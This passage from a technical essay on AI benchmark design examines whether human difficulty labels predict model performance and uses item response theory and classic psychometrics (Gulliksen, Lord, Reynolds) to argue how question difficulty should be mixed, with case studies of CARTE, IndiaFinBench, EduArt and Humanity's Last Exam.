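These percentages are consistent with 38 hard, 61 medium and 9 easy tasks, 108 in total. If those are the true counts, 11.1% is one task out of nine, and the underlying rate could be almost anything below one half. About 63% of all the tasks were hard for agents, so 76.3% is only modestly above average. The cut-off for agent-easy was also very hard to meet, because even the best setup, using Claude Opus 4.8, averaged a partial score of only 0.55.

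The results for complete success, which don't use these cut-offs, support the labels more strongly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished a longer task.

In mathematics, models tend to do worse on questions that people label as harder, but the relationship is loose. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, tested 35 language models on 2,000 difficult questions that already had levels on a scale for contest problems from Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics-teaching company. The rank correlation between level and the models' average accuracy at that level was −0.52. It would have been −1 if accuracy had fallen with every increase in level.

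That figure compares levels rather than questions, and a level with few questions counts as much as one with many. The exact coefficients match a comparison of ten levels. With only ten points, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in eight. A separate comparison of individual questions found a weaker but far more reliable rank correlation, 0.34, between a question's level and the share of models that failed it. With 2,000 questions this can't be chance, but the levels account for only about 11% of the variation in how the questions rank by failure rate. All the questions came from a hard collection, so a set that also included easier ones might show a stronger relationship.

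The correlation with the contest levels also depended on the choice of models. It fell to 0.28 when Li and colleagues estimated difficulty from the 11 Qwen models alone.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to estimate how difficult each MATH-500 question is for models, based on results from 140 of them. MATH-500 has 500 competition questions with human difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The median estimate generally rose with the human level, both overall and within subjects, with exceptions at level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. A few exceptions are unsurprising because each combination of the seven subjects and five levels has only about 14 questions on average.

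The estimates also spread out more at the higher levels, so a level 5 label predicts a particular question's difficulty for models less precisely than a level 1 label does. The MATH-500 levels seem good enough for comparing large groups of questions, but they are a poor substitute for running the models when choosing individual questions of medium difficulty for models.

### A null result from scoring schoolwork

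Difficulty for humans didn't carry over to models at all in a study of a different task, marking children's short written answers. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results from earlier studies in which language models did the marking. It measured human difficulty by how much human raters disagreed when marking the same answers, and model performance by how closely the model's marks matched the human ones. Both measures used a version of kappa that penalises large differences in marks more than small ones.

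Hardy found no statistically detectable effect of human difficulty on model performance. Some of the tasks that people scored most consistently were among the hardest for models.

The 890 results are weaker evidence than they appear, because they all concern the same ten questions. Human difficulty therefore takes only ten values, and a simple correlation across ten points has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. A relationship as strong as the one between contest levels and average accuracy could easily have gone undetected. The examples of tasks that were easy for people and hard for models are more informative than the null result, because they show that human and model difficulty can differ completely on particular questions.

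### Why people and models find different things hard

When rated difficulty doesn't match model results, the raters may have misjudged what people can do, as the South Korean medical teachers did when their predictions barely correlated with their students' results. The mismatch could also mean that different questions are hard for people and for models. A benchmark builder needs human solve rates as well as ratings to tell these explanations apart.

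Models also misjudge what people find hard, as Xiong and colleagues found with medical exam items. This matters because some labels of human difficulty may come from models; Li and colleagues note that researchers now use language models to assign levels on the contest scale automatically. Such a level is a model's guess at how hard people would find the question, so a weak correlation with other models' results may partly reflect bad guesses.

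Even accurate human difficulty labels will probably differ from model results, partly because people and models know different things. People find a question hard if it needs a fact that few of them have met, like the link between Wilson disease and copper contraceptive devices, but a language model may have read that fact many times in training.

People hear and see with so little effort that a rater may not count perception as part of a question's difficulty, even when models find it hard. When Sakshi and colleagues had people classify 500 answers from each of two models, mishearing or misunderstanding the audio accounted for 64% of the errors by Gemini 1.5 Pro and 55% of those by Qwen2-Audio. Faulty reasoning accounted for 11% and 18%. They also found that Gemini did well on some skills, such as analysing which syllables a speaker stresses, and badly on others, such as reasoning about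 the order of events, regardless of the difficulty tier the experts had assigned. The tiers would have little to do with the results if the experts rated only the reasoning a question required, while the models failed because they misheard the audio.

Interfaces can also make a task harder for agents than for people. One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* has a promotional pop-up that drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent works from occasional screenshots, so the close button has moved by the time it clicks.

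Models can also be sensitive to wording in ways that a difficulty label doesn't capture. Li and colleagues rephrased competition questions, changed their numbers or added irrelevant details, while keeping the depth of reasoning the same. Models' accuracy fell from 80% to 69% on the questions that had been easiest for them and from 63% to 44% on the hardest. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B solved a question about a table tennis tournament but failed a more formal version with the same answer. The researchers assumed without testing that people would find both versions equally hard, but irrelevant details can mislead people too.

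Memorisation could produce the same drop. A model trained on a published contest question and its answer may get the original right and the rewritten version wrong. The human level of the original would still be correct, but it wouldn't predict that model's result. The experiment can't distinguish memorisation from sensitivity to wording, and either would weaken the link between human levels and model results.

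A task's length is a poor sign of its difficulty when the work is routine, as in Bercovich's example of cross-referencing computer logs. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went to code, file operations and direct calls to other software instead of the visible interface. *OSWORLD 2.0* avoided tasks that were long only because they were repetitive, which probably helps explain why human time predicted agents' success as well as it did. The relationship may be weaker on benchmarks with more repetitive work.

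Li and colleagues trained a program to predict which of two mathematics questions is harder for models from the text alone, without running the models. It scored about 72% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. That is accurate enough for training, where they needed a rough signal, but not for assigning questions to difficulty tiers.

### The case for keeping human labels

A human label can relate a score to how hard the tasks are for people, which a model-based tier can't. Someone who has never heard of the other agents on the benchmark learns much more from "The agent finished a fifth of the tasks that take a skilled person less than 45 minutes" than from "The agent finished a fifth of the tasks that two of four earlier agents could do."

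Human labels also don't change when models improve, which is an advantage for measuring progress over several years. A task that takes two hours will still take a person without AI help about two hours, while model-based tiers such as RealMath's become less informative as the models on their panels become outdated. Sheng and colleagues count this stability as a defect, and it is one for their purpose, because a model in training needs questions that are hard for it now.

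The mismatches can reveal specific weaknesses. An agent might be able to write complicated software but not close a moving pop-up, and its developers might not notice this if the benchmark recorded only that the task was hard for agents.

This defence is strongest for labels that record something definite, such as a solve rate or a completion time under stated conditions. It is much weaker when an expert calls a question "medium" without saying for whom. In Sakshi and colleagues' study, eight university students scored 82% overall on the test-mini questions. The published results break this score down by type of audio but not by difficulty tier. Sorting the same answers by tier would show whether the experts' labels were accurate for people, even though they were wrong for models.

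## Why questions of medium difficulty separate models best in theory

If a benchmark's builder knows how hard each question is for the models, mismatched human labels are no longer a problem, and the case for choosing mostly medium questions is mathematical. Exam researchers worked out most of it in the 1940s and 1950s, using arguments based on how many test-takers a question separates, the variance of scores, and how much each answer reveals about ability. In all three arguments, "medium" means medium for the group taking the test.

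### Counting pairs

As before, an item that k of m models solve separates k(m − k) pairs. Twelve models form 66 pairs.

| Models that solve the item | Solve rate (p) | Pairs separated, of 66 | Variance, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 27 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 32 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 36 | 0.25 |

Every item that six models solve and six fail gives the same number of pairs in which one model succeeds and the other fails. That number falls as items get harder, just as it does when they get easier. The online statistics lesson *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests (Exams)* shows that with 100 test takers, an even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 such pairs. A split of 90 to 10 gives only 900.

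The last column shows the variance of the item's scores, which also peaks at a solve rate of one half. For a single item, the two measures are equivalent, because the number of pairs it separates is m² times the variance. Both curves are fairly flat near the peak, so a builder does not have to hit 50% exactly. An item that two-thirds of the models solve separates 89% as many pairs as an item that half of them solve.

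### Gulliksen's case for equal difficulties

Medium items also spread out the total scores. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, each with a solve rate of 50%, and any two items have a correlation of 0.1. The total scores then have a standard deviation of 16.5 points. If the solve rate is 90% and the correlations stay the same, the standard deviation is only 9.9 points.

However, the ranking is equally trustworthy in both cases. Reliability, the correlation between scores on a test and scores on an equivalent test, is 0.92 for both sets of items. The medium items produce more variance, but the noise grows in proportion to the real differences. Gulliksen (1945), in *The Relation of Item Difficulty and Inter-Item Correlation to Test Variance*, proved that, in general, raising the average variance of the items raises the variance of the total scores but leaves reliability unchanged.

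Gulliksen also proved that reliability rises as the items become more equal in difficulty. One reason is that two items with very different solve rates can't correlate strongly. If 90% of solvers get one item right and 10% get another right, the correlation between the items can't exceed 0.11, even if everyone who solves the hard item also solves the easy one, whereas two items with the same solve rate can have a correlation of 1. Gulliksen therefore recommended highly correlated items of equal difficulty, with solve rates as near to 50% as possible. The proof ignores guessing, which matters for multiple-choice benchmarks.

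Gulliksen's result about item variance is not enough to support the recommendation of 50%, because it holds the correlations fixed. In *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952), Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service instead held fixed how closely each item depends on ability. He calculated that a 100-item test has a reliability of 0.94 for a group that solves half the items and 0.91 for a weaker group that solves 14% of them. The overall loss is small, but the test distinguishes poorly between the weakest members of the second group.

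### How much one answer reveals

Item information shows where on the ability scale a question is useful. On the two-parameter item response curve, a small increase δ in a model's ability raises its chance of success by about aP(1 − P)δ. That is the signal. The noise comes from the chance element in a single right or wrong answer, which has a variance of P(1 − P). Squaring the signal and dividing by this variance gives a²P(1 − P)δ². Item information is this quantity without the δ²:

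I = a²P(1 − P)

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an item's information as the uncertainty of the response weighted by the square of the item's discrimination, a. For a given a, information reaches its maximum of a²/4 when the probability of a correct answer, P, is one half. This happens when the model's ability θ equals the item's difficulty b.

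The noise is also greatest at that point, but the curve is steepest there, and the gain from the slope outweighs the extra noise. At the extremes, scores are stable only because they barely change with ability. Lord gives the example of very weak solvers who average 0.3 correct answers, while noticeably stronger ones average 0.31. An examiner can't tell from a solver's score which group the solver belongs to.

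Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Doubling each item's information therefore reduces the error about as much as doubling the number of items.

### Two models half a unit apart

Suppose two models have abilities of 0.25 and −0.25, and every item has a = 1. The next table compares items matched to the two models (b = 0) with items that are three units too easy (b = −3).

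| | Matched items | Items three units too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's expected score | 56.2% | 96.3% |
| Weaker model's expected score | 43.8% | 94.0% |
| Expected gap | 12.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Items needed to show the gap | 123 | 686 |

The last row gives the number of items at which the expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The formula is

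n = 1.96² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)²

where P₁ and P₂ are the two models' chances of success. On the easy items the noise falls by a factor of 2.3, but the gap falls by a factor of 5.5, so the builder needs more than five times as many items. Even 123 matched items give only about a 50% chance of a significant result, since luck will push the observed gap below the expected one half the time. For an 80% chance, the builder needs about 250 matched items or 1,400 easy ones.

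These numbers assume local independence, which Allan Birnbaum set out in the 1968 chapter *Some Latent Trait Models*. It means that once a solver's ability is known, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. Questions about the same passage often break this rule, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. If the questions come in groups of five and results within a group still have a correlation of 0.2 after accounting for ability, the number of items required rises from 123 to about 221.

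The calculation also assumes that the two models succeed and fail independently. Similar models tend to miss the same items, which makes the gap between them easier to measure. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 across these items, about 61 matched items are enough.

### Correcting for guessing

If c is the chance of guessing correctly, the item response curve becomes

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

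Guessing makes correct answers less informative, particularly from weak models, because a larger share of them are lucky. Information now peaks at an ability above b:

θ = b + (1/a) ln[(1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 2]

With four options, c is 0.25. If a = 1, the peak is 0.31 units above b, where a model has a 68% chance of answering correctly. Changing a changes the peak's distance from b but not this 68% chance.

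Lord had already argued that multiple-choice tests are most reliable when all items are equally difficult and their solve rate is somewhat above the halfway point between chance and 100%. Lord (1951) reached this conclusion in *An Investigation of the Relation of the Reliability of Multiple Choice Tests* by comparing hypothetical tests that differed either in average difficulty or in how widely their difficulties varied. Lord thought that many multiple-choice tests of the time were too hard on average and varied too widely in difficulty. Lord (1952), in *The Relation of the Reliability of Multiple-Choice Tests to the Distribution*, reported the same pattern for reliability and for the relationship between test scores and underlying ability.

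The right-hand column below gives the average solve rates that *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests (Exams)* attributes to Lord's 1952 article.

| Options | Halfway between chance and 100% | Peak of item information | Lord's best average solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| 3 | 67% | 73% | 77% |
| 4 | 63% | 68% | 74% |
| 5 | 60% | 65% | 69% |

In the last two columns, the information peak is the chance of success at which an item is most informative about one solver of known ability, while Lord's figures are averages for a whole group. Lord's figures are higher, probably because groups include weak solvers, who mostly guess on hard items.

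On a four-option benchmark, then, an item with a 50% solve rate is harder than ideal. For a model with a 50% chance of solving it, the item carries about 72% as much information as the best four-option item with the same a. Erring on the easy side is also safer, because with four options and a = 1, an item two units too easy carries 2.8 times as much information as an item two units too hard. Without guessing, the two would be equally informative.

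Guessing lowers the information an item provides, even when the builder chooses the best difficulty. When a = 1, the peak information of a four-option item is 0.155, compared with 0.25 for an item that no one can guess. A builder therefore needs about 1.6 four-option items to replace one item that can't be guessed, if their discrimination is the same.

### Medium items that separate nothing

An item with a 50% solve rate can separate strong models from weak ones, but is not guaranteed to. If twelve models all answer by tossing a coin and six happen to be right, the item separates 36 pairs, the maximum, but on average the better model is right in only 18 of them. A wrong answer key can be worse, because the weaker model may be marked correct in most of the pairs, as happened on the history item in the invented table.

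The variance of an item can be divided into two parts to show what is missing. One part is the average of P(1 − P) across the models, which is noise. The other is the variance of P itself, which reflects real differences between the models' chances of success. Here are three items with a solve rate of 50%:

| Models' chances of success | Noise | Real differences | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
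| All models 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half the models 80%, half 20% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Half the models 100%, half 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The total variance is therefore only an upper limit on the part that reflects real differences between models. That part is useful only if the stronger models are more likely to answer correctly.

Discrimination can also matter more than difficulty. An item with a = 3 provides 9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.81 units of information about a model with a 90% chance of solving it, while an item with a = 1.5 provides only 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56 about a model with a 50% chance. Discarding the first item as too easy and keeping the second therefore loses information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the most informative items for a typical model combined high discrimination with difficulty near that model's ability.

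However, high discrimination helps over a narrower range. The item with a = 3 carries 0.02 units of information at two units from its difficulty, less than half as much as an item with a = 0.5 at the same distance. A set of very steep medium items can therefore separate models near the middle extremely well but provide almost no information about the rest.

All these calculations assume that one ability determines the chance of success. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that the standard curves then give a stronger model a higher chance of success on every item. If one model is better at chemistry and another at history, no single difficulty is medium for both models in both subjects. A builder can calculate difficulties separately for each subject, but this leaves fewer items for each estimate.

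### When better items favour a spread

The pair count also treats each item on its own, so it misses when several items separate the same pairs. A benchmark's items could all be equally difficult, and so precise that every model with ability above that difficulty solves them and every model below it fails. If six of twelve models solve one of these items, the same six will solve all the others. The benchmark will then separate the same 36 pairs however many items it has, because six models will score 100% and the other six will score zero.

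Two items of different difficulty separate more pairs of models than two of equal difficulty. If four of twelve models solve the first item and eight, including those four, solve the second, the models fall into three groups of four. Together the items separate 48 pairs, although each separates only 32 on its own. Eleven items with different difficulties can put all twelve models in order.

Real items are noisier, so including several items of the same difficulty can still help. Different models get lucky on different medium items, and adding items averages out that luck. The choice between a peaked test, whose items have nearly equal difficulty, and a test with a spread of difficulties therefore depends on how noisy the items are.

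In 1952, Lee Cronbach and Willard Warrington used hypothetical tests to study whether items should vary in difficulty. Reynolds (1965), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Distributions of Item Difficulty*, summarises their result: the more strongly items correlate with one another, the more widely their difficulties should vary if the test is to work across the whole range of ability. Their work is the classic case for varying difficulty, but they advised keeping it constant in most tests because they thought items in tests of mental ability usually had low correlations. They thought constant difficulty would make these tests work less well only for people of extremely high or low ability.

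Lord came to a similar conclusion by comparing five hypothetical tests of 100 free-response items that differed only in how much their items varied in difficulty. The peaked test, whose items were all equally difficult, discriminated best at every ability from 2.5 standard deviations below the average to 2.5 above it, which covers about 99% of a normally distributed group. Lord's items had an underlying correlation of 0.20 with one another, and he warned that higher correlations make a peaked test worse at the extremes of ability.

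The balance can change when items are more discriminating. Suppose one test has 100 items with b = 0, and another has 20 items at each of b = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. All items have a = 1.5, and guessing plays no role. The table gives the standard error of a model's estimated ability.

| Model's ability | All items at 0 | Items from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
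| 3 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

The peaked test gives a more precise estimate for models within about 1.2 units of the centre. Beyond that, the spread test is better. For a model with an ability of 2.5, each item centred on 0 carries about a tenth as much information as an item matched to that ability. This matters when a builder wants to compare the best models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) likewise found that a large share of benchmark items carried almost no information about the weakest and strongest models.

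If the models' abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the peaked test is more precise for about 78% of the models. That share falls to 46% if the standard deviation is 2. Less discriminating items widen the range of abilities over which the peaked test is more precise. With a = 0.85, about the slope of Lord's items, the crossover moves from 1.2 units to 1.8. Lord's own range was even wider, partly because the monograph used a slightly different response curve.

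### Medium for which models?

The difficulty of a peaked test should match the ability of the models that the builder wants to tell apart, which may not be the average ones. Lord gives the example of a single scholarship for the best of 100 candidates. The examiner should choose items that the two most able candidates would get right about half the time. The solve rate of the other candidates doesn't matter. It could be nearly 50% if everyone has similar ability, or zero if the top two are far ahead.

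Under this advice, an exam for selecting the top 10% of a group may need items that more than 10% of the group can solve. People often took the advice to mean items that 10% can solve, but Lord (1953), in *Optimum Level of Item Difficulty*, showed that this can't be right in general. With items like those in Lord's monograph and a normally distributed group, a candidate at the boundary of the top tenth has a 50% chance of solving items that 28% of the whole group solve, so items with a 10% solve rate would be too hard for that candidate.

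*Optimum Item Difficulty for a Multiple Choice Test* (Sorum, 1958) gives a way to calculate the best solve rate for five-option items, allowing for guesses. For AI benchmarks, the same reasoning means that a question half of all models solve may be much too easy to separate the top two, and one that most models fail may be ideal. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model's progress through training, the most informative items were very easy at first and very difficult by the end.

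### Peaked and spread tests in practice

A more reliable test does not always measure ability much better. Brogden (1946), in *Variation in Test Validity with Variation in the Distribution of Item Difficulties*, calculated how closely scores on hypothetical tests would follow the ability they were meant to measure. For tests of ordinary length on a single subject, with difficulties arranged symmetrically around the middle, the choice of difficulties had little effect on how closely scores followed ability, but more effect on reliability.

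*The Relationship Between Item Difficulty and Test Validity and Reliability* (Myers, 1955) found a similar pattern in the results of 1,600 first-year students at 12 American colleges. One pair of 24-item tests consisted of medium items, which 40% to 74% of students passed. Another pair consisted of equal numbers of easy and hard items. The average reliability was 0.69 for the medium tests and 0.63 for the others, a statistically significant difference. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the easy-and-hard tests would have needed about 31 items to match the medium tests' reliability.

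The medium tests were not significantly better at predicting students' average grades. Grades depend on more than the ability a short exam measures, so they may have been too crude to reveal a small advantage. Myers's comparison also provides little evidence about tests with an even spread of difficulty, because the second pair of tests had no medium items.

Reynolds compared three kinds of test, using existing exam answers from 1,423 natural science students and 909 social science students at Michigan State University. The peaked tests had 50 items with solve rates between about 46% and 63%, and the even-spread tests had 50 items with solve rates from about 22% to 93%. The third kind grouped its items at four difficulties, which Reynolds chose to separate students with different letter grades. Instructors had graded the students without using these exam scores.

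| | Peaked | Even spread | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science: reliability | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Natural science: correlation with grades | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Social science: reliability | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Social science: correlation with grades | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The peaked test correlated best with grades in both subjects, and the differences were statistically significant. It was also much more reliable in natural science, where its items discriminated slightly better on average than those of the even-spread test (0.48 against 0.46). In social science, its items discriminated slightly less well (0.39 against 0.40), and its reliability was about the same. Better items may therefore explain part of the higher reliability in natural science, but item quality is a less likely explanation for the better correlation with grades in social science.

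The poor results for the third test are weak evidence against choosing items for particular boundaries. Reynolds set the difficulty of its items from the share of students who earned each grade or better, which is close to the mistake Lord had warned about. To separate the top 12% of natural science students, Reynolds used items that 12% to 20% of students answered correctly. Each item had five options, so random guessing would have been correct 20% of the time. The items were probably too hard, or too misleading, to separate the top students from the rest.

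Reynolds also checked how well the tests separated students with adjacent grades. The peaked test did significantly better than the even-spread test in three of six comparisons, but one of these results contains an error. For C and D students in social science, the thesis uses a gap of 6.27 points between average scores on the peaked test, which is the natural science figure. The averages it reports for the two social science groups differ by only 2.63 points. The even-spread test separated A from B students in social science somewhat better, which would fit Cronbach and Warrington's reasoning about the top of the range, but that difference fell just short of significance.

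### Matching the spread to the models

A peaked set is better when a builder wants to compare models of similar ability or decide which ones pass a single threshold. It also works well for models with a wider range of ability if the items are noisy and correlate weakly with one another. A spread of difficulties is better when the models differ greatly in ability, the items discriminate sharply, and the builder needs reliable scores at both ends of the range. It is also safer when the builder doesn't know how strong the models will be.

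Wright and Douglas turned this choice into a rule in *Best Test Design and Self-Tailored Testing*. The test builder first estimates the mean and standard deviation, S, of the test-takers' ability. The question difficulties should then centre on that mean and range from 2S below it to 2S above. For a single solver, S represents the builder's uncertainty about that solver's ability.

Following the rule loses some information about an average model, and the loss grows with S. When a = 1, models don't guess and S is 0.25, the difficulties cover only one unit, and evenly spaced items carry 2% less information about an average model than a fully peaked set. If S is 1, they carry 24% less, but they carry 15% more about a model two units from the average and 45% more about a model three units away.

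## Setting the mix of difficulties and testing whether it works

A benchmark builder who wants mostly medium questions has to decide what counts as medium, and for which models. Once some models have answered the questions, the builder can check the mix by counting how many pairs of models each question separates, or by estimating how precisely the whole set measures models of different ability. In several published benchmarks, the results of these checks don't match the labeled difficulty tiers.

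### CARTE and the argument for medium

*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a multiple-choice benchmark that tests language models on the 13 regions of metropolitan France, with topics ranging from farming and transport to local vocabulary. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 4,354 candidate questions from French documents. Two volunteers checked a quarter of them, and Claude Opus 5 screened the rest, using the volunteers' verdicts as examples, which left 3,173 questions.

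The researchers then tested 32 fairly small models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and sorted the questions by the share of models that answered each one correctly.

| Models that answered correctly | Tier | Questions at first | Final benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Easy | 808 | 808 |
| 40% to 80% | Medium | 1,393 | 1,387 |
| 10% to 40% | Hard | 782 | 937 |
| Under 10% | Suspiciously hard | 190 | none |

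Volunteers researched the answers to the 190 suspicious questions. They rejected 41, usually because statistical sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible, and confirmed the other 149 as hard. Six more questions moved from medium to hard, which left 3,132. The 22% rejection rate is about three times the 7% of questions that volunteers judged incorrect in the first check, as one would expect if hard questions are more likely to have wrong answer keys.

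The final mix is 26% easy, 44% medium and 30% hard. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues describe it as "centered on medium difficulty to avoid ceiling and floor effects", but the medium tier is the largest mainly because it covers a wide range of solve rates. It spans 40 percentage points, compared with 20 for the easy tier. If questions were spread evenly over all solve rates, 40% would be medium. CARTE's questions are most concentrated in the easy tier, with about 40 per percentage point of solve rate, compared with 35 in the medium tier and 23 in the hard tier. Lowering the boundary between easy and medium from 80% to 60% would probably make easy the largest tier, even with the same questions.

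Other benchmark builders give similar reasons for avoiding the extremes. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) cites warnings against benchmarks that are "too easy, too difficult, or insufficiently discriminating". Spinaci and colleagues take the wide spread of difficulty in EduArt, their art-history benchmark, as evidence that it is neither trivial nor impossible. These are good reasons not to concentrate questions at either extreme, but an even spread would also satisfy them. Justifying medium as the largest tier requires the further argument that medium questions give the most information about the models being tested.

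CARTE's published scores show how much that depends on the models. The table gives the percentage-point gap between the highest and lowest accuracy in each tier for models given no worked examples.

| Models | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 that set the tiers | 74 | 68 | 23 |
| The ten best of the 32 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Three stronger models | 0.2 | 4.5 | 20 |

The wide gap on easy questions comes from a few models that scored little better than guessing. Among the ten best of the 32 models, the medium and hard tiers separate models about equally well. The three stronger models, which were not used to set the tiers, scored 92% to 97% on the medium questions, so only the hard tier separates them by much. Even that tier mostly separates Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 89%, from two GLM models, at 69% and 70%. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues point out that an earlier Gemini model wrote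 the questions, which may have helped Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Counting what the questions separate

Medium is also the largest tier in IndiaFinBench, Pall's set of 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. The specialist who wrote the questions labelled them by the number of reasoning steps. The 160 easy questions (39%) require finding one fact in a passage. The 182 medium ones (45%) require combining several clauses or doing a calculation, and the 64 hard ones (16%) involve several regulations or complex arithmetic.

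Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard questions for only three of the twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the steepest decline, from 83% on the easy questions to 69% on the hard ones. Pall treats the lack of a steady decline in the other nine models as a fault in the difficulty labels, not in the models.

Sorting the questions by the number of models that solved them gives a more useful description of the mix.

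| Models that solved the question | Questions | Pairs each question separates, of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| None or all 12 | 148 | 0 |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 11 |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 20 to 27 |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 27 to 36 |

All twelve models solved 143 of the 148 questions in the top row. The 134 questions in the bottom row make up a third of the benchmark but account for 69% of the separated pairs. The average question separates about 15 pairs, so the 406 questions together separate about as many pairs as 170 evenly split questions would. These counts come from string matching, so some of the separation may reflect formatting.

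Pall's lesson for benchmark builders is that covering a field and separating models are different goals. If an expert writes a question that every competent model can answer, it makes the coverage more complete but doesn't help rank those models.

EduArt's questions have high discrimination on average, although most are not of medium difficulty. Of its 871 questions, 511 (59%) had a solve rate of at least 70%, 295 (34%) fell between 30% and 69%, and 65 (7%) were harder. The average correlation between a question's result and the total score is 0.51. Of the 831 questions with a defined correlation, 684 (82%) reach 0.30, which Spinaci and colleagues use as the threshold for a good question. The twelve models differed greatly in ability, with overall scores from 29% to 83%, so even fairly easy questions could separate the weak models from the rest.

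With only twelve models, a question unrelated to ability would reach 0.30 by chance about one time in six. Chance can't explain an average of 0.51, but a "good" label on a single question is weak evidence that the question is related to ability.

EduArt's multiple-choice questions barely separated the best models, but a harder format separated them widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 1.4 points apart on single-answer multiple choice, but scored 79% and 6% on finding the wrong words in a text. Some of that gap may come from how the models handle an unusual answer format rather than what they know about art.

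Schroeder and colleagues' school-science benchmark failed the same kind of check more clearly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write questions based on American teaching standards, with about equal numbers testing recall, conceptual understanding and applied reasoning. The final sets had 1,078 questions for middle school and 1,150 for high school. Each of nine models answered every question three times, and the researchers called a question trivial if at least 95% of the answers were correct.

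More than half the questions were trivial in 64 of the 72 combinations of topic and question type across both school levels, and in one combination every question was. Average discrimination ranged from 0 to 0.24 and was highest where the fewest questions were trivial. Balancing the types of reasoning had not balanced the difficulty. The best model, OSS-120B, scored 99% on middle-school recall questions and 98% on applied ones. Schroeder and colleagues ask whether their questions are too easy or whether models have mastered school science, but either would make strong models hard to rank with these questions.

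### Where a benchmark is precise

Item response theory gives a more detailed check, because it shows how precisely a benchmark measures models at each level of ability. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) includes only questions that leading models failed when it was built. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tests whether the exam measures the strongest models precisely, using 513 text-only questions, about a fifth of the exam.

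Their analysis used 29 models. Every model failed the same 85 questions, so the researchers fitted two-parameter curves to the other 428. The total information from these questions was highest at an ability of −0.35. The middle 80% of the models had abilities between −1.14 and −0.26. Precision fell sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest models were. The exam therefore seems to measure ordinary models more precisely than the best ones, even though the average solve rate on the 428 questions was only 17%.

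The exact position of the peak is unreliable. Refitting the curves from different random starting values moved the peak and changed the median difficulty. Depending on the starting values, 14% to 26% of the questions had an estimated discrimination (a) above 5, which Sharma and colleagues reduced to 5. A question with a = 5 carries up to 6.25 units of information, as much as eleven questions with the median a of 1.49. The questions with the least stable estimates therefore have the most influence on where the peak appears. The curves also don't account for guessing, although some questions had only two options.

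Other results were consistent across the starting values, including which models ranked highest and which subjects were most informative about strong models. The estimates may understate precision for future models, because they could not use the 85 unsolved questions. Some of those questions may separate future models, while others may have wrong answer keys.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, examined 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, using twelve models that are now outdated. They used neural networks to estimate a four-parameter curve, which has both a lower limit, c, and an upper limit, d. The information in a question is then

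I = a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / ((d − c)²P(1 − P))

which reduces to the earlier a²P(1 − P) when c is 0 and d is 1. The difficulty of even the hardest questions rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. On a question with a = 1, b = 1 and no guessing, a model with an ability of 3 succeeds 88% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether choosing questions differently would rank the strong models better. They compared the resulting rankings with one from two public websites where people vote on models' answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

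| Questions | Variance of strong models' scores | Kendall's tau with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.0010 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 0.0009 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 with the highest discrimination | 0.0000 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 with the most information | 0.0030 | 0.90 |

The values of tau are consistent with a comparison of seven strong models, which form 21 pairs. In that case, the ranking from the full set would match the human votes on 13 pairs, and the ranking from the 1,000 most informative questions would match them on 20. The most discriminating questions separated strong models from weak ones so sharply that the strong models got practically identical scores on them.

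This is the most direct evidence here that a better choice of questions can improve a ranking. It supports choosing questions that match the models being compared, regardless of tier. But it covers only seven models, and human voters reward style as well as ability. Zhou and colleagues also estimated the questions' properties from the same models they then ranked.

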